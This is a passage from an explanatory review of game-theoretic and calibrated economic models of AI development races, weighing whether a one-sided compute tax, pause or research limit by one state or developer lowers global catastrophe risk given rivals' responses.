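According to the same post, there are exceptions in which the careful racer should pay the lower price. If it is also better at performance research, it should pay less over a middle range of θ, which shrinks as the difference in d grows. American officials may well see their own country as such a racer, both more careful than China and ahead of it. The careful racer should also pay less if it is worse at safety research than its competitor and θ is low. But a racer that both cares more about safety and produces it more efficiently should still pay the higher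 price, which Jensen says defies his intuition.

Jensen suspects that these findings depend on the assumption that the loser can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a racer that can't win has no reason to cut corners. Here the laggard always has a reason to buy some performance, and often responds to a rival's price advantage by making riskier choices instead of giving up. Results in the appendix are similar when only the winner can cause a disaster, but they hold over a narrower range. In one example, helping the less worried racer was safer at every θ under the base case, but only at modestly high values of θ under the winner-only rule.

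### How much weight the results can bear

Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they repeatedly computed each racer's best response to the other's choices until neither racer's choices changed. They then checked each claim at many combinations of parameters, concentrating on those that seemed most plausible. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not as proofs, so there could be exceptions at combinations they didn't test.

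The model also leaves out entry, exit and the passage of time. Each state chooses its spending once, so it can't wait to see whether its rival is catching up, and it can't build up safety knowledge that will protect it later.

The payoff also has no separate term for enmity. A safe defeat is worth 0 to every state, however much it dislikes its rival, and only d can vary. On the scale used earlier, where a victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0, a safe defeat is worth d/(1 + d), which corresponds to an enmity of 1/(1 + d). This gives an enmity of 0.5 when d is 1 and 0.33 when d is 2. Because a lower d is equivalent to a higher enmity, the "less worried" rival could equally be a very hostile one.

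Jensen and colleagues' model also simplifies by leaving out a third use of compute, serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes this use in a model of a single regulated developer and examines who should give up compute for safety research. In the baseline scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking the compute from customers alone cuts that chance to 51 percent without delaying progress. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise have received during the takeoff. A taxed developer could likewise protect both its speed and its safety research by serving fewer customers, at least until the lost income began to constrain it. In that case, the tax would affect the race less than Jensen and colleagues' model implies.

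But Gan doesn't think customers should always pay for safety. If capability research takes up more than about 64 percent of a developer's compute, slowing that research becomes the cheaper way to fund safety. At least 73 percent of one leading developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts for 2026.

Later work supports the general finding that making AI development more expensive can help or harm, but for different reasons. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the outcome depends on how many firms are racing, not on how performance affects safety. The effect of extra resources changes sign when firms start to race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Neither model has been tested on data from real developers.

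The contrast between small and large interventions also appears in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models a supply chain where one company creates a general-purpose AI and another adapts it to a particular field. Weak rules that apply only to the second company can make the product less safe. Stronger rules that apply to both can improve both safety and performance, because each company can then rely on the other's effort. The parallel is loose, since two rival states do not share a product.

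Jensen came to doubt that changing prices is an "especially promising" way to improve safety. In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarises a follow-up paper with the same co-authors, he reports that a subsidy developers can spend only on safety research improves safety more than cheaper compute they can use as they like. Two other schemes can work considerably better for the same money. One pays a subsidy only to developers whose plans an auditor certifies as safe enough, and the other penalises developers that fail the audit.

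A government could design its tax along these lines by charging only developers that miss a safety standard, or by refunding the tax to those that meet it. This would remove the main danger in the θ = 0.5 column, where the taxed state cuts safety spending, because those cuts would now raise its tax bill. The rival would still face no penalty. If meeting the standard took compute away from performance, the taxed state would still fall behind, though it would be safer.

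## What do calibrated models of fast AI progress find when only one side slows down?

A tax might delay one country's AI by a few months, but most of the models discussed so far don't include calendar time, so they can't show such a delay. Two working papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, do include it. One models several developers in the same country racing for a commercial prize, and the other models a leading country and a laggard. In these models, one side slows down by putting a smaller share of its compute into capability research or by following a rule that limits its pace. Neither paper includes a tax.

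Both papers date from November 2026. Gan, their only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of its output. He calibrated the models by choosing parameters that reproduce certain target numbers. Most of these targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supposes, "for the sake of example", that the fastest stretch of AI progress lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. These numbers are guesses about a scenario, so everything calculated from them is also a guess.

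### How danger builds up

Gan calls these 18 months the takeoff period. Capability, F, rises from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists). At full speed, a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Progress accelerates because compute keeps growing and better models do research faster, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

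The danger in any month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of having a system of a given capability, which accumulates with every month spent at that level. The term with k is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. At the usual 5 percent share, a year of safety research cuts all later danger to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. H is the sum of λ over the takeoff, and the disaster risk is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, three quarters of H accumulates in the last three months.

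A developer that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at that level, which adds risk. At full speed, the extra knowledge reduces risk about four times as much as the longer exposure increases it, so a month of delay makes the takeoff safer. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only increase the risk.

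In the baseline, a developer that halves its research share to 25 percent lowers the risk that its own work causes a disaster from 75 to 66 percent. Its safety share stays at 5 percent, so the improvement comes entirely from having more time, not from extra precautions.

### What four months cost

Gan's contest function depends only on arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive the race is. In the baseline, κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

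Halving the research share delays arrival by 4.1 months. If only one of two otherwise equal racers is delayed, this formula multiplies its odds of winning by e^(−0.075 × 4.1), or 0.735, which lowers its win probability from 50 to about 42 percent. Gan doesn't report this figure, which we calculated by assuming that the rival carries on as before.

To set κ, Gan assumed that three racing developers would each put 50 percent of their compute into research, then calculated how decisive the race must be to make them do so. He did not use data about prizes or market shares. The 50 percent assumption determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of total value, so he also assumed a prize share of one half. The table shows the same calculation with other inputs.

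| Inputs | κ per month | Delay from halving the research share | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.075 | 4.1 months | 42% |
| Race half as decisive | 0.038 | 4.1 months | 46% |
| Race twice as decisive | 0.150 | 4.1 months | 35% |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months, κ refitted | 0.096 | 5.4 months | 37% |
| Disaster risk at full speed is 25%, κ refitted | 0.010 | 4.1 months | 49% |

The last row, which assumes a less dangerous takeoff, is the most surprising. Developers then need much less reward for speed before they choose to race, so the fitted race is hardly decisive and a four-month delay has almost no effect. The 42 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that racing at full speed would probably end in disaster.

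If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no degree of decisiveness (κ) makes a research share of 50 percent an equilibrium.

### One of three developers slows down

In Gan's main experiment on restraint, one of three equal developers fixes its research share at a lower level and the other two choose their best responses. He compares this with a rule that holds all three to the same low share. The 0.06 percent share in the table would be best for the three developers if they chose together. The last column follows from his formula but does not appear in the paper.

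| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Disaster risk, one restrained | Disaster risk, all restrained | Share of the common rule's reduction achieved | Restrained developer's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 1% |

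One developer's restraint achieves less than a third of what the common rule does, mainly because two thirds of the danger comes from the other two developers. Even the most extreme restraint would lower the disaster risk only to about 61 percent if the rivals ignored it. The rivals instead slow down somewhat, which brings the risk to 57 percent.

In this experiment, no developer becomes more reckless because a competitor has fallen behind. There is also no winner effect, because each developer's work is dangerous regardless of who wins.

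### When do rivals slow down?

The rivals' response depends on how much they have to lose. If there is no disaster, each developer keeps a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. Gan shows that a small act of restraint by one of N equal developers makes the others slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times the business. With three developers, the right-hand side is also three, so rivals don't respond to a very small restraint, although the table shows that they slow down in response to larger ones. With four developers, the prize would have to be worth more than eight times the business.

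With two racers, the right-hand side is zero. The rival therefore slows down whenever there is a prize to win at all.

With two racers, the rival has the same reasons to slow down as in the model of Jensen and colleagues. It gains less from extra speed once it is ahead, and it has more to lose from a disaster. But when one of three equal racers drops back, each rival's chance of winning rises from one third towards one half. The outcome becomes more uncertain for them, which gives them a reason to speed up.

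Gan states the condition for equal racers, but the formula behind it also works for unequal ones. With two racers and a prize three times as valuable as the business, a rival speeds up in response to restraint only if its own chance of winning is below one third. A tax on a state with a commanding lead would therefore make the rival race harder, as in the simple Tullock contest, where the switch came at even odds. (If we treat B as what a state keeps after a safe defeat, a prize of three times B corresponds to an enmity of 0.75.)

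The experiment with three developers says little about how much two states would gain from one state's restraint, because each of two racers accounts for half of the danger. In the two-developer version of the baseline, each puts about 11 percent of its compute into research, the takeoff lasts 27.7 months and the disaster risk is 53 percent. Solving Gan's equations for the case where one of them halves its share gives the following results, which he does not report:

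- The restrained racer arrives 4.9 months later than before.
- Its rival cuts its own research share from about 11 to about 9 percent.
- The restrained racer's win probability is 43 percent. It would be 41 percent if the rival had not responded.
- The disaster risk falls from 53 to about 46 percent. If both had halved their shares, it would have fallen to about 41 percent.

Restraint by one side achieves roughly 60 percent of what the same restraint by both would, about twice as much as with three racers.

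All of this concerns companies that sell to the same customers, operate under the same law and are equally careful. The objection to a one-sided tax is about a rival that is behind and less careful, so we need the two-country paper to assess it.

### A leader and a laggard

In the two-country model, the laggard starts six months behind. It advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap in capability each month. At the start, these discoveries account for 81 percent of its progress. Its own research moves only as fast as the leader's would with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. It builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate.

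In this part of the paper, the laggard's research and safety programmes follow a fixed path, whatever the leader does. The laggard still slows down when the leader does, but only because it has less to copy. AI Futures Project researchers expect China to slow for the same reason, since the American models its companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. The results below therefore leave out any change in how careful the rival chooses to be, which other models predict.

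Because the laggard depends so much on copying, it needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch up with a leader that stops completely. A leader that only slows down still completes the takeoff first if it keeps a constant share of at least 0.85 percent of its compute in capability research. A tax that halved the leader's research share, from 50 to 25 percent, would leave it far above that minimum.

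We can also solve Gan's equations for that case. The leader takes 22.1 months instead of 18 and still wins. By then, the laggard has covered about 40 percent of the capability scale. The combined disaster risk from both countries falls from 80 to about 74 percent. The laggard's programme adds slightly more danger than before because the race lasts four months longer, but the added safety in the leading country outweighs it. With these inputs, the tax neither makes the leader lose nor raises the combined risk, so the objection fails.

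Gan himself studies much stronger restraint. The table gives his results for several rules that bind only the leader.

| Rule in the leading country | Global disaster risk | From the leader | From the laggard | Global risk if each side stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moves to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
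| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 2.5% for research, usual 5% for safety | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.85% for research, usual 5% for safety | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

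(The columns for the two countries give the chance that each causes the first disaster. Because of rounding, they don't always add up to the total.)

Too much restraint can increase the global risk, even when the leader stays ahead. As the leader's research share falls from 50 to 2.5 percent, the risk falls from 80 to 57 percent, but at a share of 0.85 percent, the risk is back up to 72 percent. At that share, the takeoff lasts 47 months, which gives a laggard that learns about safety only half as fast years to reach dangerous levels of capability. Most of the remaining danger comes from the laggard.

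The share of 0.06 percent, which was best for developers with no foreign rival, would let the laggard overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. Even then, the leader might not lose the race. If it stood still for 36 months and then resumed at full speed, it would still finish first, in month 39.6, because the laggard would have nothing left to copy after passing it. Gan points out that a temporary lead might itself be decisive, for example if a country could use it before either side had finished.

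### Why it matters when the leader slows down

Two of the rules in the table make the world more dangerous than no rule. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger under a cap. A limit on research models forces developers to do research with models that are some months old. If we ignore the laggard, the ceiling lowers the leader's own disaster risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the limit lowers it to 68 percent. With the laggard in the race, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the limit raises it to 87 percent.

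Both rules have most of their effect late in the takeoff, when models are powerful and do much of the research. The leader then spends a long time at a capability level where every month is dangerous, and the laggard has time to catch up. As a result, two countries are running very capable systems, one with much less safety knowledge. Under the ceiling, the laggard's share of the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

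Early restraint avoids this. Under the most successful rule, the leader pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff and moves all of its research compute into safety. Both countries' systems are still relatively weak then, so waiting is not very dangerous. The pause also delays the leader less than one might expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

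A year-long pause by the leader alone reduces the global risk to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent if both countries pause. The leader uses up its entire lead in those 12 months, but a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent.

Constant limits on research compute fall between early and late restraint, because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

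The AI Futures Project draws nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It prefers a risk ceiling to fixed compute shares because the ceiling adds time late in the takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's baseline leaves out the second advantage, since a month of safety research is as productive early as late. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that time at lower levels of capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy models, and Gan's laggard makes most of its progress that way. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and on how much the laggard copies.

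### How the two-country results depend on the inputs

The most important assumption is that the danger from both countries ends once one of them finishes, for instance because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's programme. The last column of the table shows the results without this assumption. The year-long pause then leaves a global risk of 94 percent, because a laggard with poor safety knowledge eventually finishes too. Risk in that column is lowest with the slowest leaders, because a laggard with little to copy also takes longer and learns more about safety.

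In that case, the risk depends most on how much the laggard learns about safety. If it builds up safety knowledge as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk after the leader's pause is 62 percent instead of 94. If it keeps its own slower learning and also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 47 percent. When neither country slows down, better safety learning in the laggard lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

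How much the leader can slow down also depends on how much the laggard relies on copying, which Gan inferred rather than measured. The AI Futures Project estimates that the raw lead is four to eight months and that the laggard would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In a simplified version of the model, that range of leads implies that copying accounts for 58 to 94 percent of the laggard's progress.

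A rival that did all of its own research would be harder to stay ahead of. It would need half of the leader's compute to keep pace from six months behind without copying anything. Such a rival could overtake the leader if the leader cut its research share below 25 percent and the race lasted long enough. The 25 percent figure comes from applying Gan's condition for keeping the lead to this rival. Halving the leader's research share, which was harmless against the baseline laggard, would leave the leader with no margin here.

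A longer takeoff weakens the case for pausing alone. If it lasts 36 months at full speed, the leader's best time to pause is almost 15 months after the start, and the pause leaves a global risk of 49 percent instead of 29.

Gan calculates that if the leader improved its security enough to halve the rate at which its discoveries reached the laggard, it could pause for 15.2 months and bring the risk down to 18 percent. Slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter would lengthen the pause only to 13.5 months and leave a risk of 24 percent. The second result also suggests that if the laggard taxed its own developers, the tax would have little effect, because most of the laggard's progress comes from elsewhere.

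### What a tax would have to do

In these models, the pace of progress depends on how much compute goes into capability research. Halving the share of compute used for research therefore causes the same delay as halving the developer's total compute and keeping the share the same. A 100 percent tax on compute would cause this delay by halving the amount the developer could buy, if its budget and research share stayed the same.

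The table extends this calculation to other tax rates, for one of two equal racers whose rival does not respond.

| Tax on compute | Compute left | Delay | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 1.3 months | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 4.1 months | 42% |
| 300% | 25% | 8.6 months | 34% |
| 900% | 10% | 15.1 months | 24% |
| 1,900% | 5% | 20.4 months | 18% |

Delays grow so slowly that a tax of ordinary size would do far less than the restraint Gan studies. To cut research from 50 to 2.5 percent of the original compute, a government would need the tax in the last row, or a higher one if developers cut the compute that serves customers instead.

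A tax on all compute would also make safety research more expensive, whereas Gan's restrained developers keep their safety programmes intact. His equations don't capture this problem, because in them safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. Suppose instead that halving the amount of safety compute slows learning by about 15 percent, as halving the share would. A developer that lost half of its compute to a tax would then face a disaster risk from its own work of about 75 percent, the same as without the tax, because slower learning would cancel almost all the benefit of the extra four months. If the tax exempted safety compute, the risk would be 66 percent.

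The rules in the two-country table support the same conclusion. Under the two year-long pauses, the global risk is 29 percent if developers use the compute freed from research for safety and 71 percent if they use it to serve customers. Moving a fifth of all compute from customers to safety, without slowing research, does as much good as cutting research to 2.5 percent. A tax moves compute to safety only if the government spends the revenue on safety or gives rebates for safety work. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, should pay for safety research.

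When the slowdown came would depend on what the government taxed. A flat tax on research compute would work like a constant limit on the research share and spread the delay over the takeoff. A tax that rose with a model's capability, or applied only to the largest training runs, would slow the leader mostly at the end, much like the risk ceiling. A tax that discouraged developers from building data centres would also slow the leader mostly at the end, because the shortage of compute would grow each month. Gan's results do not include this effect. To imitate the year-long pause, a government would have to set a prohibitive rate on capability research at the start of the takeoff, exempt safety research, and remove the tax before the laggard caught up.

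## Would a self-interested government tax its own developers, and could its restraint lead the rival to stop?

The discussion so far has taken the tax as given and covered what the models predict will follow. A government that cares only about its own country might impose the tax for two reasons. First, its developers may be running a risk that falls mostly on other people at home, and the tax would correct their behaviour. Second, the tax may change what the rival does, which could make it worthwhile even if the developers were already as careful as the government wanted.

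### Both reasons in one line of algebra

Suppose the taxed state's developers race at speed x1 and the rival at speed x2. The government's payoff, U, counts everything that matters to its own country, including a disaster. If a tax slows the developers by one small unit and the rival reacts, the government's payoff changes by

−∂U/∂x1 − (∂U/∂x2)·(dx2/dx1)

(The revenue drops out, because it only moves money from the developers to the treasury.)

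The ∂U/∂x1 term is the effect of slowing down while the rival keeps its speed. If developers wanted exactly what the government wants, they would already have chosen the best speed, where a small change makes no difference, so the term would be zero. Developers who ignore part of the damage from a disaster go faster than that, so the government gains by slowing them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their own future profits. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

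But developers may also ignore part of what their country loses by coming second. A company that loses the race loses profits, while its government may fear that the country will lose its independence. If that omission is the larger of the two, the government will think its developers are too slow and will want to subsidise them.

The other term is the effect of the rival's reaction. A faster rival is bad for the taxing state, so ∂U/∂x2 is negative. Through this term, the tax therefore helps the state if the rival responds to its slowdown by slowing down too, and hurts it if the rival speeds up.

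### Where the idea comes from

*International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Barbara Spencer and James Brander, 1983) models two firms in different countries that compete for export sales. Each firm wants its rival to believe it will spend heavily on research, because the rival would then cut back. Announcing the spending isn't credible if it would be unprofitable. A government subsidy makes it profitable, so the rival believes the announcement and cuts back, and the subsidized firm's extra profit can exceed the cost of the subsidy. When both governments subsidize, both countries end up worse off.

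In the same paper, a government that can also subsidise exports directly should tax research, because firms already overspend on it to intimidate their rivals.

Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman (1986) showed in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly* that whether a government should subsidize or tax its exporter can depend on how firms compete. If firms choose how much to produce, a rival responds to higher output by cutting its own, and the best policy is a subsidy. If they set prices, a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. The government should then tax its exporter, which raises both firms' prices and profits.

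Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole called this kind of restraint the "puppy-dog ploy" in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984). A firm using the ploy makes itself small and harmless so that its rival has no reason to fight. This works only if the rival responds with restraint of its own and the firm can't easily become aggressive again.

A one-sided tax can also be a puppy-dog ploy. Dixit found that an underdog in a simple contest over effort, with no possibility of disaster, gains by committing to less effort. In that contest, a state's best tax equals its disadvantage in unit cost. If a unit of effort costs the state 2 and its rival 1, the state should add a tax of 1, which is 50 percent. Its developers then choose the same effort as Dixit's underdog, and the state gains just as much. A state with a unit cost of 0.75 against the same rival should instead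 subsidise its developers by a third, and two equal states should do neither.

Some of the trade theory carries over to a race in which a disaster would harm both countries. The government still has to move first, the rival has to see the move and believe it will last, and the gain depends on which way the rival reacts.

Other parts of the trade models do not carry over to an AI race. In those models, a firm's profits are its country's interest, so the government has no need to correct the firm's attitude to risk. The rival's reaction also comes entirely from the market, whereas in an AI race the risk of a shared disaster gives a rival with better odds of winning an extra reason to slow down. The rival's speed also matters more in an AI race, because a state that provokes its rival into racing harder may not survive to correct the mistake, while an exporter that misjudges its competitor loses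 sales.

### A stop that the rival copies

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the strongest case for restraint. In its model, two developers, which could be firms or states, advance their technology at the same speed until each stops permanently. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The danger depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies. It comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends when both have stopped.

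A developer whose rival has stopped weighs the percentage by which continuing would raise its profits each month against the monthly chance of a disaster that would wipe out all of them. It stops when the chance of disaster is at least as large as the percentage gain. If the two developers are level, the race can go no further than this point.

The proof works backwards. A developer left alone in the race at the ceiling would stop, so if either developer stops there, the other sees this and stops at once. Each therefore knows it can end the race by stopping, and both prefer this to continuing together. In every equilibrium, neither goes past the ceiling, even without a treaty.

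When one developer stops before the ceiling, its rival continues for a while but stops earlier than it otherwise would. In one of the paper's examples, the two share a prize according to their technology, the contest is fairly decisive, and the technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. If both continued to the ceiling, the chance of disaster would be 89 percent. But one of them does better to stop about a third of the way before the ceiling. The other stops a little further on, and the chance of disaster is 73 percent.

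The side that stops first gets 31 percent of the prize instead of half, but its expected payoff is about 11 percent higher than if both had gone to the ceiling, because it is more likely to survive to enjoy its share. This is close to what a self-interested government would hope to achieve by restraining its own side. The rival gains even more, so each side would prefer the other to stop first. In a less decisive version of the example, neither gains by stopping early.

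One developer's restraint can have only a limited effect here, because whatever it does, the other continues at least as far as it would have gone with no serious competitor.

### Slow news and irrational rivals

All of this assumes that each side sees the other stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that find out only after a random delay. During the delay, the developer that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes.

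In the paper's main numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. If we read both as annual rates, racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster each year. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if the rival takes more than 15 years on average to respond, because racing is so dangerous that stopping is worthwhile even if the rival follows very late. With shorter delays, both sides eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot the ceiling. The overshoot shrinks as news travels faster.

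Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each side thinks that the other may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop whatever happens. With the same values and an average delay of two years, the model gives the following:

- If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9 percent, both sides race to disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational rivals may both stop at once or both race forever.
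- Above 17 percent, a state can be willing to stop first, and two rational rivals are unlikely to race forever. At a 50 percent chance of rationality, the probability that they do so is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds look encouragingly low, but they come from an extremely dangerous race. If the chance of disaster is 42 percent a year instead of 63, a state needs to think its rival at least 44 percent likely to be rational before restraint has a chance. (And when the rival really is irrational, stopping doesn't prevent the disaster.)

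Faster news about whether the other side has stopped can make restraint harder before it makes it easier. A side that stops first loses less, but so does a side that waits to see whether the other has really stopped. In the same example, if each side thinks the other is about 8 percent likely to be rational, they can stop together when the average delay is longer than about 28 months. Both race forever when the delay is between seven and 28 months, and restraint is possible again when it is below seven months.

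### Pausing until safety catches up

A permanent stop is a lot to ask of a government. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let both sides speed up or slow down whenever they like. Danger in their model comes only from outrunning safety research, and the leader may wait for the follower to catch up. The two then advance together no faster than safety research allows, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

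The two sides can sustain pacing in equilibrium only if the danger of racing is high enough relative to the profit from outrunning safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing and constant racing are both equilibria. At high levels, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

The intermediate case shows why one side's restraint might fail. In the paper's example, safety research advances at half of full racing speed. When the two sides start level, each gets 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, so both prefer pacing. But if a leader with a small advantage slows down and then finds that its rival intends to race forever, it gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would have got from racing immediately. Restraint benefits the leader only if the rival responds to it, and expecting the rival to respond, or not to, can be self-fulfilling.

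Above the higher cutoff, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if the rival never does. This is the clearest case in these two papers for a government to act alone, because the government doesn't have to trust its rival.

Faster safety research also favours pacing. Suppose, for simplicity, that the danger is the same however far the leader has outrun safety, and that its overall strength is the same as in the example. If safety research sped up from 50 to 60 percent of racing speed, the example would move from the case where both outcomes are possible to the one where racing forever is not an equilibrium. A government could try to do this by spending its tax revenue on safety research. The benefit isn't assured, because in *Safety Not Guaranteed* shared safety research sometimes made states bolder.

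### Why more danger might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and deploying it costs I. With probability π it works, and the first state to deploy gets a prize of V while the other gets little or nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each state loses D.

If the second state gets nothing, the payoffs are:

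Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 10. A state prefers deploying first to coming second if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but it expects to gain from deployment only if the prize is worth more than 3.75. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 2, deploying first gives −1.4 and coming second gives −2, so both states hurry to deploy something they expect to make them worse off. If D rises from 10 to 100, the payoffs become −19.4 and −20. Deploying first is still better by 0.6, and the suicide region is wider.

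A government that counted both countries' losses would wait to deploy until the prize was worth 6.25. Even a government that fully counted its own losses would therefore deploy too early from the world's point of view.

Tan also formalises something close to the usual objection to a one-sided tax. If a state thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the disaster terms no longer cancel, and a larger D makes it more eager to deploy first. If it puts its own AI's chance of being safe at 80 percent and the rival's at 75, the smallest prize for which it prefers to go first falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. If it puts the rival's at 70 percent, it would deploy first for any prize. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, because each state can believe this about the other.

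### When pausing serves a state's own interests

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's self-interest. In their model, each state either races or pauses to make its system safe. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. Pausing makes a state less likely to win, but one state still wins if both pause.

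A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 when the winner takes everything. A disaster costs C, which can be far greater than 1. The formulas give the lowest C at which each state prefers to pause. The table applies them to a fairly decisive race, in which racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.15 in capability.

| Leader's advantage | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses if leader races |
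|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | always | always | 3.9 | 17.8 |

If two equal states think a disaster is three times as bad as a victory is good, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this the Trust world. A state with a long lead pauses regardless of what its rival does. With a lead of 0.3, pausing while its rival races lowers its chance of winning from 95 to 82 percent and the risk of disaster from 15 to 2.7 percent.

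This is a pause, though, and not a tax, which would only reduce the leader's advantage.

Suppose C is 3 and a tax cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1. Before the tax, the leader pauses and the laggard races. After the tax, the laggard is willing to pause if the leader does, because racing is now more likely to deprive it of a victory it could have had safely. But the leader will no longer pause if the laggard races. The two countries therefore either both pause, with no risk of disaster, or both race, with a 15 percent risk.

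The tax could therefore lead the rival to pause, but the taxing state gains nothing from it in this example. Its expected payoff is 0.74 before the tax, 0.73 if both then pause, and 0.17 if both race. A self-interested leader would pause without imposing the tax.

Roussel and colleagues think mutual restraint is becoming more likely because governments and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, American opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that governments consider a disaster several times as bad as victory would be good, as the table requires. They accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

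### What happens to the danger if you hold back

Tan expects that greater danger would not change the race, and that even a limited AI disaster would have little effect. The other papers predict that greater danger would favour restraint. The predictions differ because the papers make different assumptions about how much of the danger a state still faces if it holds back.

In Tan's comparison, one state's restraint removes none of the danger, because the other state deploys instead with the same chance of disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, if one state stops and its rival does the same, there is no further danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses removes the danger whenever it still wins.

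Tan's own comparison with nuclear war illustrates the same point. The more destructive a war would be, the less willing a state is to strike first, because it can expect to survive if both it and its rival refrain.

The difference can be put into Tan's own formula. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability q that the rival would also hold back for good, leaving both with a payoff of zero. Deploying first is now better by

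πV − I − q(1 − π)D

With q = 0, the disaster still cancels. With the earlier numbers and a prize of 2, this becomes 0.6 − 2q, so the state holds back if it thinks that the rival is more than 30 percent likely to do the same. If D is 100 instead of 10, it needs only a 3 percent chance. Greater danger then deters racing strongly, as long as the state has some hope that its restraint will be returned. (If the state also thinks that its rival's AI is less safe than its own, it needs more hope than this.)

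Fudenberg and Koh get a result much like Tan's when they change the same assumption in their own model, so that a technology remains dangerous after development stops. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology then makes the race longer, because firms that already face a high risk have less future to protect. A risk that rises quickly as firms advance can still stop them.

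Tan says that his result applies to a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is a given. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose beforehand whether to cooperate, and a severe enough disaster can make cooperation stable. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the suicide region depends on the belief that the rival will accelerate, which a state's own restraint might change.

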